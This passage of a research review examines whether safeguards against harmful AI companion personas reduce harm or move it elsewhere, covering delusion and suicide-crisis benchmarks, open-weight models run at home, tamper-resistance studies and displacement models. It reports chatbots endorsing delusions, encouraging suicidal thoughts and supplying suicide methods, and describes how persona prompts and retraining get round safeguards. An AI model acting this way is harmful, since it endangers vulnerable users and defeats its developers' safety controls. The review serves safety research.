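The two results for Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible. Psychosis-bench measures whether a model avoids agreeing with a delusion and refuses a harmful request. In the 30-day script, many of the messages sound reasonable on their own, so a model has to detect the direction of the whole conversation. The gap in scores between open and disguised scripts in psychosis-bench suggests that this is harder. The studies also used different scorers (a model in one, people in the other), and Sterna and colleagues ran each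 model only once.

The 30-day study also shows that a model can recognise a problem without acting on it. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the user as possibly ill from day 21, but never advised him to stop or reduce his use of the chatbot. The three Claude 4.5 models gave that advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues thought Claude Haiku 4.5 went too far by recommending on day 3 that the user disengage, before it had tried to explain or test his fears.

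This advice may affect someone who already has a persona saved in ways the study couldn't measure, because its script sent the next message whatever the chatbot said. A user who is told on the third day to stop talking to the chatbot may phone a doctor, or he may open a different chatbot.

### Real conversations replayed on newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real users' conversations instead of invented ones. They took 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from 18 of the people whose chat logs the same research group had analysed before. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. The researchers gave these excerpts to 18 model set-ups, including two open-weight Qwen models from China's Alibaba, and asked each one to write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checked the new replies for 16 kinds of behaviour.

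This resembles importing a chat history, because a new model takes over a conversation that another model shaped. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each of three behaviours, in histories the researchers had chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorses the delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
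| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open weights) | 19.4 | 28.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open weights) | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Every new model endorsed delusions less often than the original replies did, partly because the researchers chose histories in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Almost any second attempt would look better, including one by the same model. When they reran GPT-4o, its endorsement rate fell from 85.4% to 36.7%. The original service may also have used a system prompt and memories that the researchers did not have. The GPT-4o rerun is therefore a fairer baseline than the original replies. Compared with that rerun, moving the conversation to GPT-5.4 nearly eliminates the endorsement of delusions, while moving it to Grok 4.20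 makes it more common.

In the Qwen results, whether an open-weight model was laxer than others depended on the behavior tested. The smaller model endorsed delusions less often than Claude Opus 4.7 and rarely expressed romantic interest, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies, the lowest figure of any model. A user who moved a persona there might find that it had become emotionally flat and did not object when they talked about dying. Open-weight models also varied in the older tests. In psychosis-bench, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.88 for confirming delusions, slightly better than average, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1.26, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these figures are for the models as released, before any changes by users.

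The larger Qwen model's visible reasoning shows one way a model comes to adopt a persona. The model often classified the conversation as creative writing or role-play and concluded that its reply was within the rules. In one case, where the user in the conversation history had reported real psychological harm, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could be alive within the story.

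The judging model makes errors, which matter more for small differences between models than for large ones. The group's scoring method agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time. The histories came from only 18 people, so one person's unusual conversations could influence the results, although the main comparisons between models within each family held up when the researchers left out each person in turn.

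### How length changes the ranking

A short test can rank models by risk in the wrong order. In the Anima study, Grok 4.1 Fast was the riskiest model when Lee sent a message without any history, scoring 1.65 against 0.90 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.77 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would have seemed fairly cautious in a test of opening messages alone, but with the full transcript its score rose to 2.12, and Gemini's rose to 2.08.

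The two safest models moved in the other direction. After 50 turns, GPT-5.2's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04, and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell back to 2.47 with the full transcript. An opening message about a simulation might come from someone who enjoys philosophy, but that explanation is much less plausible after 50 turns of Lee's growing distress.

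Moore and colleagues found the opposite for a later OpenAI model. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of relevant replies when it had only the usual short history, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. On average, an extra 100 messages also raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship-building behaviour by about six. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

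The studies' different starting points may explain much of the conflict. Nicholls and colleagues compared a long history with none, so the first 50 turns gave the model its first evidence of illness. Moore and colleagues started from histories that already contained the worrying material and mostly added more of the relationship. If this is right, the same model could treat a user who imports a short summary differently from one who imports a year of chats, and the longer import would not always be riskier.

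In the 30-day study, too, the ranking depended on how long the script was. Claude Opus 4.1 first raised the possibility of illness on day 21, so a 20-message test would have given it the same result as Claude Sonnet 4, which never raised it.

### Companion services in a crisis

Most of these tests accessed models through an API, but people usually talk to chatbots in an app, where the company may add its own system prompt, filters and memory. Researchers have rarely tested the app versions, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares them with the API versions in 56 conversations of 20 turns.

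*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested public chat services between May and July 2026. The team, mainly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, had an open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B, play six people in a suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly widow. The model played each person at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns and had GPT-5.4 flag nine kinds of harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as validating hopelessness or supplying a suicide method.

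A conversation counted as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five flags. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with high-intensity harm in 10.0% of its conversations, followed by GPT-5.5 at 16.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 35.8%. The companion service Replika reached 76.7% and Grok 4.3 82.5%. These were the newest models in any of the tests. Even the two best had at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations.

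Liao and colleagues tested three characters on Character.AI, all on the same default model. A "best friend" produced high-intensity harm in 85.0% of conversations, a "bully cheerleader" in 86.7% and a "therapist" in 92.5%. Changing the character's description made little difference compared with changing the service, at least on a measure where all three characters were close to the maximum.

The study tested the general assistants in their default mode, without any persona, while the companion services were playing characters. Its results therefore don't show that a persona becomes safe once a user moves it to Claude or ChatGPT. The study can't show whether Claude Sonnet 5 would stay at 10.0% while playing an imported best friend. It also can't separate the effects of the companion services' models from those of their system prompts and product design.

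Here too, a model could recognise a crisis and still reply unsafely. Grok recognised the crisis in 85.0% of conversations but had one of the highest rates of harm. Its high-intensity rate rose from 65.0% when users had suicidal thoughts to 100% when they had a plan, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. Liao and colleagues warn that such changes may partly reflect the judge's sensitivity to more explicit language. Six experts reviewed the judge's definitions but did not check how accurately it applied them to the conversations.

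### Whether any vendor is reliably laxer

xAI's Grok comes closest. Three different versions appeared in three of these studies, and each was the worst general assistant, or close to it, at resisting a delusion or avoiding harmful replies in a crisis. Even so, Grok 4.20 discouraged self-harm more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did (37.4% of replies against 28.3%). Google's Gemini models were usually weaker than the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of Grok in both of the studies that included them.

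How an OpenAI or Anthropic model treats an imported persona depends more on the version than on the company. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came first in one study and joint last in another. The next generation of Claude models reacted within a week to the script that Sonnet 4 never treated as a problem. A user who moves a persona to "Claude" or "ChatGPT" may get very different treatment depending on which version is running at the time.

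Newer versions are not always safer. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-5.4 then improved on all three. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 14,420 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. When a judging model scored the replies without the users' earlier history, the share it rated high-risk rose with each newer model, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. People may have brought harder questions to the newer models, so the rise does not prove that the models got worse. But it is a reason not to assume that a persona becomes safer each time a vendor updates its model.

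Vendors still differ enough to matter for displacement. If OpenAI restricts a persona, a user who takes it to a model that endorses delusions in 62.3% of such conversations may end up worse off, while a user who takes it to one that does so in 12.3% could end up better off. The outcome depends on where users go, which test scores don't measure.

### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user has no life outside the conversation, so Lee cannot lose sleep, tell his sister about Anima or feel humiliated when Claude drops the role. Nicholls and colleagues could rate Claude's replies as warm and safe, but they could not find out whether a man in Lee's position would accept them. The real histories in DelusionEval solve only part of this problem, because the researchers asked for one more message in each original conversation, and the people in those conversations never saw it.

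Simulated users also don't choose their service. In these studies, the researcher sends the same messages to every model, which makes the comparison fair. Real users who dislike a reply can rewrite the persona's instructions, ask again or leave. Someone who wants Anima back may try GPT-5.2, get an apology and a suggestion to see a doctor, and have Grok answering as Anima ten minutes later. The safest reply in a test could therefore send a real user to a worse service.

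Imported memories could give the next model the information it needs to avoid harming a user, but the model would still have to use it. In the high-risk cases that *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* examined, users had usually already told ChatGPT what it needed to know, such as that they had an ulcer or suicidal thoughts, either in the same conversation or in an earlier one. If Ruth's persona file says that Moss should stop joking when her messages are short, a model might follow that rule perfectly without ever asking why they have been short all month.

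## Open-weight models run by the user

Ruth could also stop using vendors' chatbots and run Moss on her own copy of a model. Once the model's parameters are on her computer, no company can change how Moss talks, read the conversations or take the model away. Many set-ups that people call local don't give users this control, because a company's server still generates the replies.

### Who controls each part

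In a vendor's app such as ChatGPT, the company runs everything. Namvarpour and colleagues note that users become attached to a companion while the company keeps control of access, memory, the model's behaviour and the stored data. With a third-party interface, a separate program stores the persona file and chat history, and sends what the model needs to a vendor's API with each new message. Ruth could instead download an open-weight model and run both the model and the program that stores Moss's file on her own machine.

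| Who can... | Vendor's app | Third-party interface that calls an API | Model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter messages | The vendor | The vendor, and whoever makes the interface | Only the user |
| Keep logs | The vendor | The vendor, for whatever reaches its API; the interface may keep its own | Only the user |
| Update the model | The vendor | The vendor, though the user can often choose among versions still on offer | Only the user, by installing another model |
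| Offer crisis help | The vendor, through messages, helpline links or human reviewers | The interface's maker, if it builds such a feature; the vendor, through the model's replies | Nobody, beyond what the model itself writes |
| Withdraw the model | The vendor | The vendor | Nobody |

The vendor still runs the model behind a third-party interface, even though the interface can feel local. Ruth may have installed it herself, and Moss's page and all the old chats may be on her own disk. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only that the API would not change "at this time".

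Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies on the Chinese social network RedNote, written while several services were restricting or retiring companions under new national rules. Some users were rebuilding their companions through APIs or on home machines. One warned that a companion running through an API could still disappear if the supplier withdrew access.

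The interface's maker also has to react when a vendor retires a model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications of many kinds handled this. It found 2,236 switches in which the developers named the new model, and only 8% of these went to a different provider. Among projects that had been through at least two retirements, 73% of the switches came after the old model had shut down. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on such changes mentioned a set of tests for the new model. If companion interfaces are similar, Ruth might open hers and get no reply, then find some weeks later that Moss is running on a successor nobody had compared with the old model. An interface that let her pick the model herself would spare her the wait, but she would still have to choose from what vendors offer.

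Ruth can check whether Moss is really local by disconnecting her computer from the internet and sending Moss a message. Moss won't answer if it depends on an API or runs on a rented server, whose owner can end the contract. A set-up can also be only partly local, for example if her computer generates the text and an online service turns it into speech.

A user who runs an open-weight model on a rented server is less likely to lose access to it than if she used GPT-4o through its API. If the server company drops her, she can run the same weights somewhere else. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-4o.

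### Which safeguards survive a download

A downloaded model keeps the habits it learned in training, so one trained to refuse certain requests, to be cautious about claims of consciousness or to suggest seeing a doctor will still tend to do so on Ruth's computer. Account checks, age bars, human reviewers and routing to a safer model are not part of the model, so they don't come with it. Neither does the vendor's system prompt, and Ruth writes her own. Classifiers, which screen messages for harmful content, are also separate programs. A developer can publish one alongside the weights, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can trivially disable such external safeguards.

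Later improvements don't reach her copy unless she installs them. Once weights are public, nobody can roll back every existing copy, according to an earlier expert report quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A developer of open weights could train its next release to reject Anima, as OpenAI did, but someone who wanted Anima would have no reason to switch to it.

Other people can also change the model before Ruth gets it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, people have retrained numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. They may not need the skill, since one person can publish a modified version for others to download if the hosting site's rules allow it.

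For harmful personas, though, an unmodified model may be enough. In *The Assistant Axis*, which reports the experiments with 275 character types described earlier, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) also gave the same three open-weight models harmful requests. With the request alone, the models gave a harmful answer 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When a system prompt first described a character likely to go along with the request, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%, with no change to the models' weights. A companion that agrees with a delusion or begs not to be deleted may also never receive a request that a model would recognise as one to refuse.

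Ordinary conversation can also push these models out of their usual Assistant character, especially when it turns emotional or philosophical. Lu and colleagues found that how far a reply strayed from the Assistant depended mostly on the user's latest message. Someone who talks to a companion late at night will probably send many emotional messages. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A vendor could have used a classifier to detect this or moved the user to another model, but when users run the model themselves, nothing interrupts the conversation unless they have set up a safeguard.

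### What it takes to run a companion at home

The first obstacle is memory in the computer's sense. A model's weights take up roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to give bytes. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users often compress them to about 4 bits, which costs some quality. For four open-weight models that researchers used in the studies discussed here, the arithmetic gives these approximate sizes:

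| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 794 GB | 199 GB |

Gaming graphics cards typically have between 8 and 32 GB of memory. A compressed 9-billion-parameter model fits on most of them, and a compressed 27-billion-parameter model fits on those with more memory. The 70-billion-parameter model needs more than one card, or a computer whose processors share a large memory. Very few home computers could hold the largest model. The model also needs memory for the text it is reading, and this grows with the length of the conversation, so a machine that can barely load the weights may have little space left for Moss's history.

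Many attached users don't have such a machine. When someone in Yuan and colleagues' study recommended rebuilding a companion locally, another user replied that they didn't own a computer. A third suggested saving the records now so that a rebuild would be possible later. In another post, a user was learning technical skills and trying to put money aside, hoping to keep a companion.

Online communities considerably reduce the skill a user needs. Users on RedNote shared export tools, tutorials, prompts and troubleshooting advice, and one described how another member had sorted and preserved a whole conversation history for them. But someone still has to maintain the set-up. If Ruth's disk fails and she has no backup, she loses Moss's file and her eight months of conversation.

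Ruth also has to replace features that the app supplied without her noticing. ChatGPT selects which of her saved details to give the model with each message. At home, she needs a program that searches 700,000 words of old chats and picks out the few relevant paragraphs. If it picks the wrong ones, Moss will seem to have forgotten her sister. To talk with Moss aloud, she needs separate software to turn her speech into text and Moss's text into speech.

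Proactive messages are even harder to reproduce at home. A language model produces nothing until a program sends it text, so when a companion asks how a shift went before its user has written, the service has prompted the model on a schedule or in response to an event. To get the same messages at home, Ruth would have to leave her computer running, set up a program that prompts the model at the right times, and find a way to send the result to her phone. One RedNote user with a home set-up complained that proactive messages were limited and that restoring the familiar emotional tone took work. Yuan and colleagues did not test any of these set-ups, so the complaints show what users found difficult but not what an expert could achieve.

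Even with all this in place, Moss may sound wrong. The Singapore Consensus puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best private ones in capabilities, but the strongest open models may be far too large for Ruth's computer. A model can also beat GPT-4o at mathematics and still be bad at playful teasing. In DelusionEval, the smaller Qwen model expressed romantic interest far less often than GPT-4o, so someone who moves an affectionate companion from GPT-4o to a small home model may find it much colder.

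A user whose companion ran on an open-weight model from the start can download the same weights and load the same persona file. If they also know the old service's system prompt and settings, very little should change. Ruth's Moss began in ChatGPT, so she can only approximate it. She could retrain a home model on her old chats to bring it closer, but this might weaken the model's safeguards even if she doesn't want to remove them. For this reason, *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how well a model's safeguards withstand changes to the model, covers harmless retraining as well as deliberate attacks.

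It is hard to tell how many people overcome these obstacles. Only one of the six moves that Lee and colleagues described was to a local model, which is too few to support an estimate. Yuan and colleagues studied what users did and, by design, did not try to measure how common it was. Download counts would not give a reliable number even for models made for role-play, because one person may download twenty models and keep none, another may share one file with several friends, and a companion running on an offline computer leaves no usage record that an outsider could count. A survey asking attached users where their companion now runs would be more informative, if it also reached people outside the forums.

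### What a developer can do before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to do its safety work before release, and that work has to withstand whatever users later do to the model. Most tests of whether safeguards hold up have involved dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and some of the best results may not apply to personas.

O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from a model's training data. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the process, a small classifier then checked them. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words). Each step adjusts the model's parameters after one batch of text. Earlier safeguards,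 added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a newer paper on models that work with proteins, still ranks filtering as the most durable method so far but calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem. It also reports that the lost ability was harder to restore in larger models.

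Filtering seems much less promising against a harmful persona. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a persona file supplies a character in the same way. A model that had never been trained on text about Sydney might not produce the character from "You are Sydney" alone, but it could still play her from the long original prompt. The team also thought the cost of good training material would hold attackers back, because the biology datasets they used and the accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, but someone training a model to be a devoted companion can use their own exported chats.

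O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but poorly for propensities, general tendencies such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests. Other teams had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour in order to avoid it. Flattery and mystical talk look more like propensities than facts. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a developer that deleted every post about Spiral Personas from its training data would gain little, and its model might be worse at recognising one.

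Adding examples of well-behaved AI to a model's training data may reduce misaligned behavior more than removing bad examples does. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on different mixtures of text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%. On questions for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

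Much of the effect lasted through later training. After the same post-training, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Most of the benefit remained when the team added the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training, so a developer would not have to train a new model from scratch. The models scored two to four percentage points lower on general ability tests.

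A developer could try the same with companions, for instance by adding stories in which an assistant declines to be an awakened being and stays kind to the person who asked. Tice and colleagues did not test this, and choosing between two written options is very different from months of conversation. They also measured the 9% and 34% using a system prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a home user can delete that prompt. The method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general.

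Activation capping, mentioned earlier, stops a model's internal activity from straying too far from the Assistant. At certain layers of the model, it applies this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the layer's activity, v is the Assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity points in that direction, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the rule changes nothing. If it is 3, the rule adds 2 in the Assistant direction, which raises it to 5. Lu and colleagues tested capping on only two of their three models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

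The capping rule is part of the software that runs the model, so a home user can leave it out. A developer could turn it on by default, which might help people who never change the defaults. But capping pulls every persona, including Moss, towards the Assistant, so users attached to a persona would have a strong reason to turn it off. To make the effect last after a download, a developer would have to train the same stability into the weights, which Lu and colleagues identify as future work.

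Before release, a developer can test how easily others could undo its safeguards. TamperBench tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification and found that current defences added after pretraining largely failed. The Singapore Consensus recommends judging an open-weight model by its worst behaviour after malicious retraining, since the developer can't prevent that retraining after release. An equally useful test for personas would not need an attacker. The developer could load a spore and a long conversation, retrain a copy on ordinary companion chats, and check whether the model still detects when a user is becoming ill.

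### Reasons to want a model of one's own

The most obvious benefit is privacy. Ruth tells Moss about her sister and her patients, and with a home model none of it has to leave her flat. Users in Yuan and colleagues' study valued local storage because it kept their records under their own control. The researchers likewise ran Qwen3.5-27B on their institution's machines to find relevant posts, so that no one's account of losing a companion would go to an outside company.

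A model run at home also gives its user continuity. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o campaign, calls companions tied to one company's systems a governance risk, because users experience a change of model as both a bereavement and an injustice. If Moss had run on Ruth's computer, the update that made it formal would not have reached it. The Singapore Consensus notes that open weights also spread power more widely and make safety research possible. Lu and colleagues needed the weights of their three models to measure how a conversation shifts a model's character, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on GPT-4o.

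The same features cause the risk. If Ruth's short messages are a sign that she is becoming depressed, no company can notice when the model is private, though a company might well have missed it too. A copy that never changes also keeps its faults. Whether Ruth is better off depends mostly on what Moss is like and how she is doing. The download is identical for any companion, but the case for a home model is strong for one that teases her about a fern and very weak for Anima.

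The #Keep4o study suggests gentler ways to retire a model, including archives, optional access to the old model and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Publishing GPT-4o's weights would be the most complete form of continued access. Supporters could have kept their companions for good if they could buy or rent the hardware. But OpenAI would have permanently released the model with which the vast majority of the cases Lopez found began, and could not have corrected it afterwards. If OpenAI instead kept the old model on its own servers for adults who asked for it, it could leave its filters and crisis messages in place and close the service if people came to harm, though those users would still depend on OpenAI.

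## How to tell whether a safeguard reduces harm or only moves it

Suppose OpenAI retires a model as a safeguard, and six months later it finds half as much harmful conversation with personas per ChatGPT user. Its logs cover only the people who stayed, so OpenAI can't tell from them whether the rest recovered or took their personas elsewhere. To judge the safeguard, someone has to count the outcomes for everyone who had a persona when the model was retired.

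### Adding up the harm to existing users

Let s be the share of these users who stay with the service, d the share who move their persona elsewhere, and q the share who stop, so that s + d + q = 1. Let h0 be the average harm per user if the company had done nothing, and let hs, hd and hq be the average harm in each group after the safeguard. The safeguard helps these users as a whole if

s·hs + d·hd + q·hq < h0

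Here is an invented case, on a scale where h0 = 1:

| Group | Share of users | Harm per user | Share × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Move | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| All | 1.0 | | 0.77 |

Average harm falls from 1 to 0.77, although the fifth of users who move end up at twice the original average. The safeguard would increase average harm only if harm per user who moved exceeded 3.15, because (1 − 0.35 − 0.02) / 0.2 = 3.15.

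The result also depends on how many people leave. If 40% move and 50% stay, and harm per user in each group is unchanged, the total is 1.07, so the safeguard has increased harm overall. The company couldn't see this in its own logs, because average harm per remaining user is 0.5 in both cases.

The baseline h0 is the harm that would have occurred over the same months without the safeguard, which may differ from the harm measured beforehand. People may turn to a persona most during a bad spell that would have passed anyway. If harm would have fallen to 0.7 without the safeguard, a level of 0.77 with it means the safeguard increased harm.

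Interviews with people who moved their personas elsewhere can make a safeguard look worse than it is. The people most attached to a persona may be both the worst affected and the most likely to move it. If they would have been harmed just as much without the safeguard, moving left them no worse off, but a reporter who met them afterwards could easily blame the company for their condition.

Counting active accounts won't give the right shares either, because Ruth still uses ChatGPT for her CV after she moves Moss and would be counted among those who stayed. The harm to people who stop may not be zero, since losing a persona can itself hurt. And hd is an average over destinations whose models treat personas very differently.

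An evaluator also has to decide how to weigh lost sleep, lost savings and a suicide attempt on one scale. Average harm can fall even if a few users who move to another vendor or an open-weight model are severely harmed, so the evaluator should report severe outcomes separately.

### Counting the cases that never start

A safeguard may do most of its good for people who never meet a harmful persona. If N people already had one, and the safeguard prevents P new cases that would each have caused harm hn, the total change in harm is

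N(s·hs + d·hd + q·hq − h0) − P·hn

In the invented case, harm to 1,000 existing users falls by 230 units before counting any new cases. If the users who move fare much worse, with hd at 5, harm to existing users instead rises by 370 units. If the safeguard also prevents 500 new cases with a harm of 1 each, total harm still falls by 130 units. This calculation isn't enough to decide whether the company should accept that trade, because the safeguard would protect other people while increasing harm to existing users.

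P should exclude cases that start on another service instead. If 200 of those 500 people begin an equally harmful relationship elsewhere, P is 300, and total harm rises by 70.

### When one persona leads to others

Some users post seeds and spores, so one persona can lead to more. A simple epidemic model shows why a vendor's size might matter. The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured them.

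Suppose each persona leads to R others on average when nobody interferes. One vendor handles a share p of the conversations in which new personas could start, and it blocks a fraction e of the starts in its own conversations. Each persona then leads to R(1 − pe) others on average. With R = 1.5, p = 0.6 and e = 0.7, the result is 0.87, so each round of new personas is smaller than the last. If one round has 100 new personas, the round ten later has about 25.

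If users leave and p drops to 0.4, the result is 1.08, and 100 personas become about 216 over the same ten rounds. The vendor's safeguard works as well as before on the conversations it still reaches. To stop the spread with p at 0.4, the vendor would have to block more than 83% of starts instead of 70%.

In the spread model, every new case comes from an earlier one, but in Lopez's account GPT-4o also started personas unprompted. If 100 cases start that way in every round and the spread factor is 0.87, the number of cases settles at about 770 per round (100 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 769) instead of falling to zero. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that GPT-4o's withdrawal seemed to have ended new cases at scale, and that the behaviour came from the model's training rather than from a personality that could move between models. If so, R was probably small all along, and retraining one model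 would prevent more cases than blocking seeds on several.

The model also assumes that people give up when their attempt fails. If half of them instead succeed on another service, the 0.87 becomes 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5), or about 1.19, and the spread continues even though no existing user has left. Market share may also be the wrong value for p, because people who share seeds can recommend the services where those seeds work.

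The value of e may not stay at 0.7 either. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that if laboratories suppress these personas, subtler ones will appear within months, with new symbols and channels that nobody monitors. If e fell to 0.5 while p stayed at 0.6, the result would be 1.05.

A single R also hides large differences between cases. Most users in Lopez's collection had no project such as spreading seeds, so a few active posters may account for most of the spread. If so, stopping them would reduce the spread more than the average suggests. Posts that enter a later model's training data could affect all of that model's users at once, which a count of one persona leading to another can't represent. The model of spread also assumes an endless supply of people who might respond to a seed, but a real population would eventually run out of them.

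There is too little follow-up evidence to estimate R. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, someone who had tracked the original cases, evidently Lopez, reported that only about half were still active in December. A moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum about the risks of AI, had the impression that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, but hadn't analysed any data. The first observation is about how long old cases last, not how many new ones they produce. Both declines could also be due to people leaving Reddit.

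### Crime that moves and crime that doesn't

Criminologists have long studied displacement. Critics of locks, street lighting and cameras often argue that offenders just go elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of such measures, which make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. Each evaluation allowed some check for displacement, and together they provided 574 separate observations.

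Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a diffusion of benefit, meaning that crime also fell where the measure did not apply. They could calculate an overall result for only 13 studies, and in those, displacement tended to be smaller than the original gain.

The percentages count observations rather than crimes, so they don't mean that a quarter of the prevented crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and readers should treat the figures as a general guide. About half of the wider pool of more than 200 evaluations did not check for displacement. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) notes that earlier reviewers often had to rely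 on whether a study reported displacement.

The crime studies are good evidence against assuming that harm always moves in full, but weaker evidence of how much would move with personas. A burglar put off by a well-lit street has to find another street and accept new risks there, and may not bother, whereas Ruth can move Moss in a weekend without leaving her flat. Burglars also want things that many houses contain, while an attached user wants one persona. Some users may give up when no copy seems right, and others may keep searching long after a burglar would have stopped.

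A safeguard on one chatbot could also reduce persona-related harm on others, an effect called diffusion of benefit. For example, a user who stops believing that one chatbot is conscious may lose interest in trying to awaken others.

### What Reddit's bans did on and off Reddit

An online community can move to another site almost as easily as a chatbot persona can move to another model. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied Reddit's 2015 ban of two forums, one for mocking fat people and one for racist abuse. The study matched 22,211 regular users of the first forum and 3,347 of the second with users of related forums whose accounts were similar in age, popularity and activity.

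After the ban, 21% of the first forum's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Among those who stayed, the use of hate words from a hand-checked list fell by more than 80% relative to matched users. The forums these users moved to showed no significant rise in hate speech.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit. But they found 1,536 users of the fat-mocking forum with identical usernames on a rival site, Voat, where the abuse continued in successor forums. They wrote that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet less hateful. They measured s and hs well but had very little information about d and hd.

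Even measurements of the people who stay can mislead. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that earlier studies included comments from the banned forums, so part of the fall in hate speech came simply from removing the place where people had written most of it. Their study of Reddit's ban of about 2,000 forums in June 2020 excludes those comments. After the ban, the most active users of the banned forums wrote 10% more comments in the rest of Reddit, and affected users' comments there contained about 20% fewer slurs.

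This is a much smaller improvement than 80%, though the forums and measures of hate speech also differed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko see little sign that people left for other platforms, but their data come only from Reddit, and someone can comment more on Reddit while posting on a rival site. A persona researcher could make both mistakes with ChatGPT's logs, by mistaking a filter's removal of conversations for an improvement in users' behaviour and by taking continued use as proof that nobody moved.

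*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Supporters of Donald Trump left r/The_Donald when Reddit stopped most of them from posting there, and members of r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, left after Reddit banned it. The study used more than six million posts to compare the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

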